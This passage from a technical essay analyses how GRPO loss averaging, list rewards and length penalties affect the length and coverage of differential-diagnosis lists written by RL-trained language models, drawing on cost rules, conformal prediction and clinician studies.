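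Later measurements suggest a modest effect. *R$^2$PO* (2026) compared an early GRPO checkpoint with a later one on 100 grade-school mathematics questions. Wrong answers grew from 281 tokens to 295, while correct ones stayed at about 212. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) compared GRPO with a method that penalizes long failures more heavily. Wrong answers averaged 748 tokens under GRPO and 739 under the alternative in one test, and 781 and 759 in another. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) accepts the argument about the formula but considers the effect on GRPO minor, because the contributions of good and bad responses roughly balance within a step. It finds a stronger bias in GSPO, a related algorithm that works with the probability of a whole response.

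Dropping the division does not guarantee short responses either. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) averaged over all tokens in the group instead of within each response. On one competition benchmark, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way still wrote more than 12,000 tokens per answer and scored 19.5%, while the best version trained with a length penalty wrote about 6,600 and scored 24.7%. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), the changes that reduce bias in Dr. GRPO also make its updates noisier.

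The choice of average decides what length does to a response's influence:

| Averaging | Weight of one token | Weight of the whole response |
|---|---|---|
| Within each response (original GRPO) | Falls with length | Independent of length |
| Over all tokens together (token mean) | Independent of length | Grows with length |
| Division by a fixed constant (Dr. GRPO) | Independent of length | Grows with length |

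Liu and colleagues designed Dr. GRPO to remove the division by response length, and their derivation from the expected reward supports removing it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends averaging within each response, which restores that division, and wrongly describes Dr. GRPO as a remedy for the token mean, which it blames for length bias. Its warning about the token mean has some merit for long lists that succeed. If the hard question's responses contain 100 tokens of reasoning and five per candidate, a response with ten candidates has 150 tokens and one with two has 110, so under the token mean the longer response has 1.36 times as much influence when their advantages are the same size.

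Taveekitworachai and colleagues report using verl 0.5.0 and GRPO without the KL term, but do not say how they averaged the loss. In March 2025, Liu and colleagues listed verl among five open-source projects whose loss code divided by response length. By the end of May, verl's manual gave the token mean as the default and noted that all its GRPO example scripts used it. Taveekitworachai and colleagues therefore probably used the token mean, in which case the bias that Liu and colleagues describe did not contribute to the long lists in their medical study. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* says that TRL, another widely used library, also no longer divides by response length, and cites Liu and colleagues' paper as the reason. Because the name "GRPO" no longer indicates which average is used, a designer can find out which bias applies by checking the setting in the training script.

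### Lists that do not end

A response ends when the model writes a special stop token or reaches the token limit. The medical study allowed 4,096 tokens per response in training and 8,192 for most models in evaluation.

If the limit cuts off a response during the reasoning, there is no list and no correctness reward, but if it cuts off the list, the candidates already written can still be scored. The study's prompt asked for a heading followed by numbered lines, with no end marker, and neither the reciprocal-rank formula nor the format reward requires a stop token. A correct answer in third place can therefore earn 1/3 even if the list breaks off at candidate 600.

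The study's evaluation figures suggest that its scoring program gave credit for unfinished lists. When asked to reason first, MedGemma 4B, a medical model from Google, averaged 8,180 tokens per response, so nearly every response must have reached the limit. Yet comparing its average list length with and without empty lists implies that about 87% of its responses contained a readable list, and the judge model found a correct answer in about half. The program that computed the training reward may have treated unfinished lists differently.

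When a model rarely stops, a small drop in its probability of stopping can make its lists much longer. Suppose a model ends its list after each candidate with a fixed probability *s*, so its average list has 1/*s* candidates. Lowering *s* by a tenth of a percentage point barely changes the average length for a model that stops one time in three. If *s* is already 0.2%, the same change doubles the average from 500 candidates to 1,000. Training that gradually discourages stopping, as the hard question did, can therefore seem harmless for a long time before lists suddenly reach the limit.

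The model starts repeating itself when it has run out of plausible candidates but is still unlikely to end the list. It has to write something after the next number, and copying an earlier line fits the pattern of the text so far. Each copy strengthens that pattern. This can happen without any list reward. Taveekitworachai and colleagues saw varied lists turn repetitive in a model that had learned only from written multiple-choice examples, and they suggest that it had seen too few lists to learn when to end one.

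A list reward does little to fix the problem. A response cut off at the limit contains no stop token, so if it scores above its group's average, the update reinforces thousands of tokens that continued the list and none that ended it. When the loss is averaged over tokens, a 4,096-token response also has about 27 times the influence of a 150-token one. If the long response scores below the average, the update discourages the repetition with the same weight, but a long list that gives the model's best guesses before it starts repeating will often score at least as well as the other responses.

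Runaway responses may also explain part of the puzzle about the two list rewards. On list questions, the model trained on reciprocal rank averaged 319 tokens per response, with a standard deviation of 1,154. The model trained on the any-position reward averaged 165, with a standard deviation of 177. If about 2% of the first model's responses ran to the 8,192-token limit and the rest averaged 150 tokens, the mean and standard deviation would be close to the reported values. Other mixtures would fit too, but a spread that wide means that a few very long responses pulled up the average. The first model's higher average list length may therefore come largely from a few lists that failed to stop, and its typical list may be much closer in length to the second model's.

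## Deciding how many candidates the list should hold

The right list length depends on how much harm a missing answer and a wrong candidate each cause, and a designer can estimate both before choosing any penalty. Seventeen candidates may be too many for a doctor, while a program that can check each one automatically may need more. The calculations below are not from published sources unless the text names one.

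### A rule based on costs

Let *M* be the cost of a list that leaves out the right answer, and *c* the cost of reading and ruling out one wrong candidate. Suppose the reader considers every item. A candidate with probability *p* of being right then saves *pM* on average and costs (1 − *p*)*c*, so it belongs on the list when

$$pM > (1-p)\,c, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > \frac{c}{M+c}$$

This is the earlier inequality from the theory of ranking, and it depends only on how harmful a wrong candidate is relative to a missed right answer. A designer can estimate this by asking the list's users how many wrong candidates they would accept to catch one more right answer. If they say 25, the threshold is 1/26, or just under 4%.

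A reader who recognizes the right answer and stops there spends less effort reading, on average. If *S* is the probability that the answer is already on the list, the reader reaches the next candidate and finds it wrong with probability 1 − *S* − *p*. The candidate is then worth adding when *pM* > (1 − *S* − *p*)*c*.

### One patient, two readers

The patient in the earlier example had five candidates with probabilities of 0.40, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03. Suppose the model can add five more at 0.02 each, ten at 0.01 each and seventy at 0.001 each, which together make up the remaining probability. A list without the right answer causes a loss of 100 units, no matter where the list is sent.

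In one hospital, a program checks every candidate on the list against test results already on file, and each wrong candidate carries a penalty of 0.5 units. In another, a doctor in a busy emergency department has to think about every candidate, and the penalty for each wrong one is 4 units.

| List length | Coverage | Expected cost with the automatic check | Expected cost with the busy doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
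| 1 | 0.40 | 60.3 | 62.4 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 31.7 | **43.2** |
| 10 | 0.83 | 21.6 | 53.7 |
| 20 | 0.93 | **16.5** | 83.3 |
| 90 | 1.00 | 44.5 | 356.0 |

The program does best with a list of twenty candidates, and the doctor with a list of four. Giving the doctor the program's list would nearly double her expected loss, even though it covers far more of the possibilities. But if she could recognize the right diagnosis on sight and stop reading, twenty candidates would be best for her too, because she would read the later ones only when the earlier ones were wrong.

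The best length also varies between questions, so no fixed number suits them all. At the doctor's threshold, a patient whose candidates have probabilities of 0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 should get a list of two, while a patient with ten candidates at 0.10 each should get all ten.

Some omissions are also worse than others. If missing a torn aorta carries a loss of 1,000 units, the doctor's list should include it at a probability of 1%, because the expected loss is 10 units from omitting it and 3.96 from including it. If missing a strained chest muscle carries a loss of 20 units, the list should leave it out even at 10%, because the expected loss is 2 units from omitting it and 3.6 from including it. The any-position and reciprocal-rank rewards treat both omissions alike.

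### When a long list is worth having

Long lists make the most sense when a later step can verify the candidates. If that check is reliable and easy to run, wrong items do little harm and nobody has to read them, so a designer may reasonably accept a precision of 5% in exchange for higher coverage.

Older diagnostic software gives a rough idea of how much coverage extra candidates can add. The systematic review *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators* reports that the correct diagnosis came first in 23% and 28% of cases in two studies, and appeared among the first ten in 44% to 78% of cases in other results. These figures come from different systems and patients, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much nine more candidates would add to any one list.

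*Effects of Combinational Use of Additional Differential Diagnostic Generators* added the top ten diagnoses from a second program to an existing list, which raised the chance that the list held the correct diagnosis by about 10%. If that means ten percentage points, each added item raised coverage by about one point, or slightly more if the two lists overlapped. That gain justifies the addition for the automatic check above, whose threshold is 0.5%, but it is well below the doctor's threshold of 4%.

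The check has to be accurate as well as easy to run. Suppose the program confirms 2% of wrong candidates, and its errors are independent. With nineteen wrong candidates, the chance of at least one false confirmation is 32%. If a false confirmation is as bad as a miss, the expected loss from each wrong candidate rises from 0.5 to 2.5 units, and the best list shrinks from twenty candidates to five.

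### Scoring a set by its size

Machine-learning researchers have studied a similar choice under the name of set-valued prediction, in which a classifier that is unsure returns several classes instead of one. Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification*, bring most of the existing scores under one formula. A set that misses the true class earns nothing, and a set of *s* classes that contains it earns *g*(*s*), which usually falls as the set grows. The expected score of a set *Y* is therefore

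$$U(Y) = g(s)\,P(Y)$$

where *P*(*Y*) is the total probability of the classes in the set. For any given size, the best set consists of the *s* most probable classes, so a program only has to compare one set per size.

The best number of classes to return depends on *g*. If *g*(*s*) is always 1, the score is coverage, and returning every class is always optimal. If *g*(*s*) is 1/*s*, the score is precision, and a single answer is always optimal. Mortier and colleagues give the example of ten classes with a probability of 0.1 each. Returning all ten earns 1/10 with certainty, while returning one earns 1 with probability 1/10. The expected scores are equal, so precision doesn't reward expressing doubt. They conclude that *g*(*s*) has to exceed 1/*s* for sets of more than one class, a point they credit to Zaffalon and colleagues (2012). *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*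 (2019) says a correct set should earn at least as much as picking one of its members at random would earn on average.

The F-scores meet this condition. del Coz, Díez and Bahamonde (2009), in *Learning Nondeterministic Classifiers*, use

$$g(s) = \frac{1+\beta^2}{\beta^2+s}$$

where a larger *β* gives more weight to coverage. A correct set with one superfluous class earns 0.67 when *β* is 1 and 0.83 when *β* is 2. They prove that the classifier should go down the classes in order of probability and stop at the first *r* for which

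$$\sum_{j=1}^{r} p_j \ge (\beta^2+r)\,p_{r+1}$$

For the patient above, this gives one candidate when *β* is 1, three when it is 2, four when it is 4 and twenty when it is 10. The inequality also implies that neither of two common shortcuts, returning a fixed number of candidates or stopping at a fixed total probability, maximizes the F-score on every question.

If large sets are tolerable, Mortier and colleagues suggest a concave discount, which falls slowly at first and faster later. One of their formulas is

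$$g(s) = 1-\alpha\left(\frac{s-1}{K-1}\right)^{\beta}$$

where *K* is the number of possible classes, *α* is the loss for returning all of them, and *β* now sets the shape of the curve. With 101 classes, *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 2, ten superfluous classes cost 0.005 and a hundred cost 0.5. This would suit an automatic check that handles a few dozen candidates easily but not several hundred.

These scores are still in use. *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (2026) calls one family of them quite popular and notes that a program can find the sets that score best under it in about the time it takes to sort the classes.

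A discount for size differs from a cost per wrong candidate when the model knows very little. Suppose its best five guesses have probabilities of 0.004, 0.0015, 0.001, 0.0005 and 0.0003. These are a hundredth of the patient's first five, so their proportions are the same, and the F-score rule with *β* = 4 again selects four. The doctor's cost rule selects none, because no candidate reaches 4%. As with precision and F1, a miss earns zero at any length, so a hopeless list costs nothing extra. (Using such formulas as training rewards raises further problems, which belong with the choice of a length penalty.)

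### Fixing the coverage instead

Conformal prediction begins with the coverage the designer wants and then tries to keep the sets small. For a target of 90%, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Collect 99 questions with known answers that the model has not trained on.
2. Record the probability that the model gave to the right answer on each question.
3. Sort these probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 90th.
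4. For each new question, list every candidate with at least that probability.

If the 90th value is 0.02, the patient above gets ten candidates, and the patient whose first candidate has a probability of 0.90 gets four. Inaccurate probabilities tend to make the lists longer, but they don't break the coverage guarantee, which is the method's main advantage.

The guarantee is an average over questions, though, so we can infer little from it about any one patient. Coverage could be 95% for common diseases and 50% for rare ones and still average 90%. The guarantee also requires new questions to resemble the calibration questions, so a hospital with different patients would need to calibrate again.

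| Approach | The designer chooses | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost rule | *M* and *c* | Lowest expected cost | Accurate probabilities and a fixed cost for each wrong item |
| Size-discounted score | The discount *g* | Highest expected score | Accurate probabilities and a discount that matches the reader's burden |
| Conformal prediction | The coverage | At least that coverage, averaged over questions | New questions that resemble the calibration set |

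The cost rule and the size-discounted score depend on probabilities that nobody knows exactly. del Coz and colleagues acknowledge that practical classifiers often produce estimates that are good enough to pick the top class but don't accurately show how likely the other classes are. A size-discounted score also does not guarantee coverage. For the patient above, the best set under F1 contains one diagnosis, which is wrong 60% of the time.

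Conformal prediction is harder to apply to free-text diagnosis because a language model can list only the diagnoses it generates, whereas a classifier can always reach full coverage by returning all its classes. If the right diagnosis is missing from everything the model writes on 15% of the calibration questions, no threshold will produce 90% coverage.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that, even with a coverage guarantee, the best way for a person to use a conformal set is "underdefined". A doctor who knows that 90% of such lists contain the correct diagnosis still doesn't know how likely each of the ten diagnoses on her list is, so she can't calculate which treatment is best.

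### How lists affect the people who read them

A wrong candidate takes time to read, and the reader may also believe it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, randomized 457 clinicians to see AI predictions with or without explanations for patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a standard model, shown without explanations, raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while those from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. When the biased predictions came with explanations, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline, and the difference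 between the 9.1-point and 11.3-point drops could easily be chance.

That experiment measured the harm of bad advice about three diagnoses, so it doesn't show how long a list should be. Its result could support a longer list if the alternatives would have kept clinicians from fixating on pneumonia, or a shorter one if every wrong suggestion can mislead them.

*Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) came closer to testing a list. Ninety medical students diagnosed six simulated patients with breathlessness, some of them with an alphabetical checklist of 17 diagnoses that included the correct diagnosis in half the cases.

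| Condition | Diagnostic accuracy | Time per case | Confidence (10–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 0.49 | 2:59 | 59 |
| Students wrote their own list | 0.53 | 3:28 | 65 |
| Checklist with the right diagnosis | 0.75 | 3:52 | 73 |
| Checklist without it | 0.43 | 4:20 | 68 |

Reading the checklist took students little time. Those who had one also wrote down their own ideas, so the fairest comparison is with the group that did this without a checklist. Compared with that group, they took 24 seconds longer when the checklist held the answer and 52 seconds longer when it didn't, or between one and a half and three seconds per item. They didn't order more tests either. In a real hospital they might have, and then *c* would include the tests.

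The accuracy figures help in estimating *M*. Students' accuracy was 32 percentage points higher when the checklist contained the right diagnosis than when it didn't, so *M* should be about a third of the harm of a missed diagnosis. It is less than the full harm because readers sometimes think of a missing answer themselves and sometimes overlook one that is listed. On the same figures, a checklist beats no list if it contains the right diagnosis at least 19% of the time. This break-even point is uncertain because the drop in accuracy from 0.49 with no list to 0.43 with a list that lacked the answer was not statistically significant. Students were also more confident with such a list than with none, although they were no more accurate, and the harm from this is harder to estimate.

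Practicing physicians gained less. Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, gave 22 physicians 16 written cases and up to two minutes for each. Half of the physicians also saw an AI program's top ten diagnoses, which included the correct one in eight of the 16 cases. Accuracy was 57.4% with the list and 56.3% without it. When the list included the correct diagnosis, physicians who saw it were right 84% of the time, compared with about 73% for those who didn't see it. When the list missed the diagnosis, the figures were 31% and 39%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but taken at face value, they imply that a list must include the correct diagnosis in roughly 40% of cases to break even, about twice the share for the students.

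The physicians also left out the correct diagnosis in 15.9% of the cases where it was on their list. In 14.8% of all cases, they wrote only incorrect diagnoses from the list. A designer who judges a list only by its coverage would miss both kinds of error.

The timing of a list can matter as well as its content. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, a trial with 297 general practitioners, seeing a list of possible diagnoses before gathering further information improved accuracy by 6 percentage points. Alternatives shown after the doctors had given a diagnosis brought no significant improvement. Showing a single suggestion can reduce the number of diagnoses doctors consider. In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners’ referral question*, interns considered an average of 1.85 diagnoses without a suggestion, 1.52 with a correct one and 1.42 with an incorrect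 one, though their accuracy did not change significantly.

None of these medical experiments compared short and long lists on the same cases. The closest test of length, *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), used 450 paid participants who were not working as clinicians. On three classification tasks, including object recognition, participants saw no suggestions, a fixed number of top suggestions or a conformal set. The fixed and conformal sets had the same coverage, but the conformal sets were smaller on average and varied in size with the model's uncertainty. Participants were more accurate with the conformal sets than with the fixed ones on all three tasks, with medium-sized effects. The experiment can't separate the benefit of shorter lists from the benefit of seeing that a long list signals doubt, but both are reasons not to pad every list to the same length.

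### Questions with several valid answers

So far each question has had one right answer, but a breathless patient may have both pneumonia and heart failure. A doctor who treats only the pneumonia has then made a mistake that a reward based on the first correct item doesn't penalize. Suppose the probabilities are independent, 0.8 for pneumonia and 0.7 for heart failure. With pneumonia at the top, adding heart failure raises the expected reciprocal rank by 0.7 × 0.2/2, or 0.07, because the second item adds to the reward only when the first is wrong. But if each missed condition carries a penalty of *M*, listing heart failure reduces the expected penalty by 0.7*M*.

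The cost rule also applies when a question has several valid answers. Each candidate has its own probability of being valid, these probabilities can add up to more than 1, and every candidate above the threshold belongs on the list. When any one valid answer is enough, as with two names for the same disease, the reader gains nothing from the second, so a reward based on the first correct item is appropriate.

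The re-marking of 1,149 medical examination questions from MedQA gives some idea of how much a reward for the first item leaves out. Taveekitworachai and colleagues examined lists from a model trained on reciprocal rank with a language model as judge. Re-marking gave credit to 43 more lists. Of the 233 lists that had been correct under the original marking, 133 (57%) contained every answer that the experts accepted.

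That share overstates how thorough the model is, because any correct list is complete when the question has only one valid answer. Of the 133 complete lists, 55 were for questions with more than one valid answer. The 100 incomplete lists must also be for such questions, assuming that the experts accepted the original answer. The model therefore found every valid answer in 55 of these 155 cases, or 35%. The true share may be higher, since the re-marking compared normalized text and could miss a synonym.

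Average precision would reward a list for including additional valid answers, which reciprocal rank ignores. If a question has two valid answers and the list has only one of them, in first place, its reciprocal rank is 1 and its average precision is 0.5. Adding the other in second place raises average precision to 1 and leaves reciprocal rank unchanged. But average precision can reward all the valid answers only if the training data include them.

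Data with only one stored answer per question also distort the cost rule. A program that estimates probabilities by comparing candidates with that answer counts every other valid diagnosis as wrong, so later candidates look less useful than they are. In the re-marked questions, accepting the experts' alternatives raised the number of lists containing a correct answer from 233 to 276, or from 20% to 24%. A designer who sets the threshold using only the original answers would cut some lists too short.

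## Choosing and setting a length penalty

A length penalty lowers the reward as the list grows, which discourages the model from adding candidates that readers don't need. Taveekitworachai and colleagues tried one on five models, and at nearly every strength the lists shrank to little more than one candidate. The formula predicts this result and shows how much weaker the penalty has to be for a list of three or four. The calculations below are not from published sources unless the text names one.

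### A penalty that multiplies the reward

The penalty in the medical study is a factor between 0 and 1:

$$LP = \max(0,\; 1-\lambda(L-1))$$

The scoring program computes the any-position or reciprocal-rank reward and multiplies it by this factor. A list with one candidate keeps its full reward. With a penalty coefficient λ of 0.1, each additional candidate removes a tenth of the original reward, so a list of eleven receives no reward even if its first candidate is right.

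The patient in the earlier examples had five candidates with probabilities of 0.40, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03. Multiplying the expected reciprocal rank by the penalty gives the following values. The highest in each column is in bold.

| List length | No penalty | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | **0.400** | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.475 | 0.333 | **0.428** | 0.451 | 0.466 |
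| 3 | 0.508 | 0.203 | 0.407 | **0.458** | 0.488 |
| 4 | 0.521 | 0.052 | 0.365 | 0.443 | **0.490** |
| 5 | **0.527** | 0 | 0.316 | 0.421 | 0.485 |

The step from one candidate to two shows why the penalty is so strong. A second candidate raises the expected reciprocal rank from *p*₁ to *p*₁ + *p*₂/2, but the penalty then multiplies the whole sum by 1 − λ. The second candidate is worth adding only when

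$$(1-\lambda)\left(p_1+\frac{p_2}{2}\right) > p_1, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \frac{p_2}{p_1} > \frac{2\lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

At λ = 0.1, the second candidate has to be at least 22% as likely as the first to be worth listing. At λ = 0.3, it has to be at least 86% as likely. The required ratio reaches 1 at λ = 1/3, and in a well-ordered list the second candidate is never likelier than the first. When λ is 1/3 or higher, a list of one is therefore best for every question, even when ten diagnoses are equally likely. Under the any-position reward, the required ratio is λ/(1 − λ), which reaches 1 at λ = 1/2.

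The same reasoning works further down the list. If a list of *L* candidates has an expected reciprocal rank of *E*ₗ and the next candidate would add Δ to it, that candidate is worth adding when

$$\lambda < \frac{\Delta}{E_L + L\Delta}$$

The right side falls as the list grows, so the best list ends just before the first candidate that fails the test. For this patient, the best list has two candidates when λ is between 0.062 and 0.158, three when λ is between 0.023 and 0.062, and four when λ is between 0.011 and 0.023.

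Multiplication also lets the best length vary with the question. At λ = 0.05, the best list has one candidate for a patient whose first two candidates have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.04, and six for a patient with ten candidates at 0.10 each. The best length depends only on the proportions between the probabilities, so dividing them all by 100 doesn't shorten the list, even though it will then almost certainly be wrong.

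### Six values of λ on one model

Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on the reciprocal-rank reward without a penalty and with five values of λ that they describe as ranging from mild to strong. By the calculation above, even the mildest value, 0.1, is too strong for a list of three on a typical question, and values of 0.5 or more rule out a second candidate entirely. A language model judged the answers for the coverage, MRR and short-answer columns.

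| λ | Candidates per list | Coverage | MRR | Accuracy on short answers | Accuracy on multiple choice | Tokens per list response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 55.0% | 41.6% | 34.6% | 12.9% | 132 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 36.0% | 33.4% | 47.2% | 37.7% | 127 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 28.6% | 27.7% | 48.3% | 33.5% | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 26.0% | 26.0% | 46.3% | 37.8% | 10 |
| 0.7 | 1.1 | 27.4% | 27.3% | 47.4% | 34.7% | 11 |
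| 0.9 | 1.0 | 27.1% | 27.1% | 46.1% | 35.5% | 11 |

The list lengths agree well with the calculation. At λ = 0.1, the model would average 1.5 candidates if it listed two on about half the questions, where the second also had a fair chance of being correct, and one on the rest. Above the limit of 1/3, the lists almost always contain one candidate, and raising λ further has no consistent effect.

Training with λ = 0.5 or above gave no visible advantage over keeping only the first candidate from each of the unpenalized model's lists. A right answer below first place earns at most half a point, so the share of questions with the right answer first is at least 2 × MRR − coverage. The unpenalized model's first candidate was therefore right on at least 2 × 41.6 − 55.0 = 28.2% of questions. The models trained at λ = 0.5 and above were right on 26% to 27%. The gap is small, and each figure comes from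 a single run.

Besides reducing the number of guesses, the penalty may lower coverage by discouraging written reasoning. At λ = 0.5, the model got 46.3% of questions right when asked for a short answer but only 26.0% when asked for a list, although its lists also contained a single answer. Under the substring rule the two formats scored about the same, 11.2% and 11.9%, so the gap consists of answers that only the judge accepts. From λ = 0.3 up, the average list response had about 11 tokens, enough for a heading and one diagnosis but no reasoning, while the same models still wrote about 60 to 170 tokens before a short answer. The formula counts candidates and does not penalize reasoning, so a designer would not expect this loss and has to check for it.

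The penalty appears to help on questions that call for one answer. With it, accuracy on short answers rose from 34.6% to between 46% and 48%, and accuracy on multiple choice roughly tripled. Taveekitworachai and colleagues suggest that training a model to write shorter, more focused output may help with tasks that need a concise response. However, the untrained model scored 43.2% on short answers, and training on lists without a penalty lowered that to 34.6%, so most of the short-answer gain could come from preventing this loss.

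The unpenalized run in this comparison averaged 4.7 candidates per list and reached 55.0% coverage, while the study's main run, with the same starting model and the same type of reward, averaged 17.0 candidates and reached 61.6%. List lengths also varied far more in the main run, which fits the earlier suggestion that a few lists that failed to stop raised its average. Since these two runs differed by almost 7 points of coverage without any penalty, the differences among the three highest values of λ could be variation between runs, but the fall from 55.0% to 36.0% at λ = 0.1 is too large to be variation of that size.

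### Four models at λ = 0.3

A second test used the any-position reward and four models that had produced very long responses when trained on it. Taveekitworachai and colleagues call their choice of λ = 0.3 arbitrary. Each cell shows the result without and then with the penalty.

| Model | Candidates per list | Coverage | MRR | Tokens per list response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 808 → 1.4 | 59.8% → 26.7% | 34.7% → 25.1% | 7,881 → 131 |
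| OpenThinker3 7B | 831 → 1.4 | 57.0% → 26.9% | 31.9% → 25.0% | 8,087 → 720 |
| m1 7B | 773 → 1.2 | 66.3% → 33.2% | 37.1% → 32.2% | 8,158 → 742 |
| AlphaMed 7B | 4.8 → 1.3 | 57.3% → 33.6% | 44.2% → 31.9% | 3,419 → 151 |

The penalty eliminated the very long lists but roughly halved coverage. For m1, a medical reasoning model, the list shrank from 773 candidates to about one while MRR fell by only five points, so a reader who looks only at the top of the list would lose little. AlphaMed, another medical model, already averaged fewer than five candidates per list, so something else must have filled its long responses.

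These responses kept their reasoning, unlike the 11-token responses in the other experiment, but their coverage was in the same range. Lost reasoning therefore cannot be the main reason coverage falls at λ = 0.3. The formula itself implies lists this short. For the patient above, the expected any-position reward at λ = 0.3 is 0.40 for one candidate and 0.385 for two.

The effects on other formats were inconsistent. OpenThinker3 and m1 scores changed by less than half a point on both short answers and multiple choice. Qwen2.5 3B lost nine points on short answers. AlphaMed gained 13 points on short answers and lost 17 on multiple choice. Each model had only one run, and scores changed in both directions, so a designer cannot assume that a length penalty will help or harm single answers.

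### Lists that escape the penalty

The penalty multiplies the reward, so a list that misses the right answer scores 0 whatever its length, as with precision and F1. Long and short misses in the same group therefore get the same negative advantage, and on questions the model never answers correctly, nothing discourages it from writing hundreds of candidates.

A correct list also scores 0 once *L* reaches 1 + 1/λ. At λ = 0.3, every list of five or more candidates scores 0. If a model starts training with lists of about twenty, every response scores 0, every advantage is 0, and the model gets no signal that a shorter list would earn more.

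The four-model test was not a hard test of this weakness. The penalized runs seem to have started from the original models, and before any list training, Qwen2.5 3B and OpenThinker3 averaged about three candidates with a plain prompt. m1 averaged 13, well past the cutoff, but training still shortened its lists, so some of them must have been short enough to earn a reward. A model that had already learned to write 700 candidates might never write a list that short, so a designer who wants to repair one should choose a penalty that still penalizes 700 candidates more than 600.

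### How GRPO rescales the penalty

Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and this can cancel λ. Suppose all eight lists for an easy question have the right answer first, and their lengths are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5. Without a penalty, every reward is 1 and the group teaches the model nothing. With one, each reward is 1 − λ(*L* − 1), and as long as no list reaches the cutoff, the advantage is

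$$A_i = -\frac{L_i-\text{mean}(L)}{\text{std}(L)}$$

The list of one gets an advantage of +1.53 and the list of five gets −1.53, whether λ is 0.1 or 0.001. So on easy questions, even a tiny penalty pushes the model towards shorter lists as strongly as a larger one.

The opposite happens on hard questions. In the earlier example, two lists of ten had the answer in fifth and eighth place, and six lists of two did not contain it. At λ = 0.1, the penalty cuts the rewards for the two successful lists from 0.200 and 0.125 to 0.020 and 0.0125. Because both rewards shrink by the same factor, the advantages stay at 2.05, 1.08 and −0.52, and the update favors the long lists as much as before. At λ = 0.3, both long lists are past the cutoff, and the group no longer contributes to training.

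λ has its intended effect mainly in groups with several hits that differ in length, alongside misses or hits at other positions. The list that maximizes the expected reward is therefore only a rough guide to the list that GRPO will produce. *Magistral* (2025), a report by the AI company Mistral on its first reasoning model, describes a version of GRPO that avoids most of this problem. It subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the group's standard deviation, and then it normalizes the advantages over a larger batch of responses to different questions. On the easy question above, the list of one would stand 0.2 above the mean at λ = 0.1 and 0.002 above it at λ = 0.001, and dividing both by a number common to the whole batch would preserve most of that difference.

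A length penalty can also push a list's reward below its group's mean even when the first candidate is right. Training then makes every token in the response less probable, including those that name the right diagnosis. DRPO, one of the methods for shortening reasoning that Nohara and colleagues compared, prevents this. It gives more weight to shorter correct responses but normalizes the weights only among correct responses, so a correct response always receives a positive signal.

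### Other ways to charge for length

The simplest alternative subtracts a fixed charge *c* for every candidate after the first:

$$R = \frac{1}{r} - c\,(L-1)$$

with 0 in place of 1/*r* for a miss. A candidate at position *k* is worth adding when *p*ₖ/*k* exceeds *c*. With a charge of 0.02, the patient above gets three candidates, because the third adds 0.033 and the fourth only 0.013. An empty list should earn 0, the same as one wrong guess, or the model may learn to write nothing when it is unsure.

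The fixed penalty also applies to misses, so it lowers the score of a long list that finds nothing. It also breaks the cancellation on the hard question. With *c* = 0.02, the list of ten with the answer in fifth place still gets an advantage of 1.96, but the one with the answer in eighth place drops from 1.08 to −1.77. Dividing by the standard deviation causes a different problem when all eight lists miss, because *c* cancels out and the advantages depend only on length. Frequent impossible questions will therefore push the model strongly toward shorter lists, however small the penalty.

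The length penalty needs a cap. At 0.01 per candidate, a wrong list of 700 scores about −7. If the same group contains one correct list of one candidate and six wrong lists of two, the 700-candidate list lowers the group's mean score so much that the six wrong lists get an advantage of +0.29, and the update makes them more probable. Capping the penalty at 0.2 changes their advantage to about −0.3. Candidates beyond the twenty-first then add no further penalty, so the cap works best alongside a hard maximum on list length.

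A designer who has estimated the costs of a miss and of a wrong candidate can set the penalty directly from them. For the busy doctor, a miss cost 100 units and a wrong candidate 4, so the reward would be the any-position reward minus 0.04 for each wrong candidate. The best list under this reward contains every candidate with a probability above 3.8%, as the cost rule requires, but it does not reward a good order. A designer who keeps the reciprocal-rank reward for that reason needs a smaller penalty, because a fourth candidate adds only a quarter of its probability to the expected reward. A penalty of 0.01 per candidate gives the same list of four.

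The table below compares these penalties with several others on four patients: the one above, one with one candidate far likelier than the rest (0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01), one with ten candidates at 0.10 each, and one for whom every candidate has a low probability (a hundredth of the first patient's). All rows use the reciprocal-rank reward except F1, which ignores order.

| Penalty | Patient above | Strong favorite | Ten equal candidates | Almost no knowledge | Does a longer miss score lower? |
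|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 1 − 0.05(*L* − 1) | 3 | 1 | 6 | 3 | No |
| Subtract 0.02 per extra candidate | 3 | 1 or 2 | 4 or 5 | 1 | Yes |
| Divide by *L* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| F1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | No |
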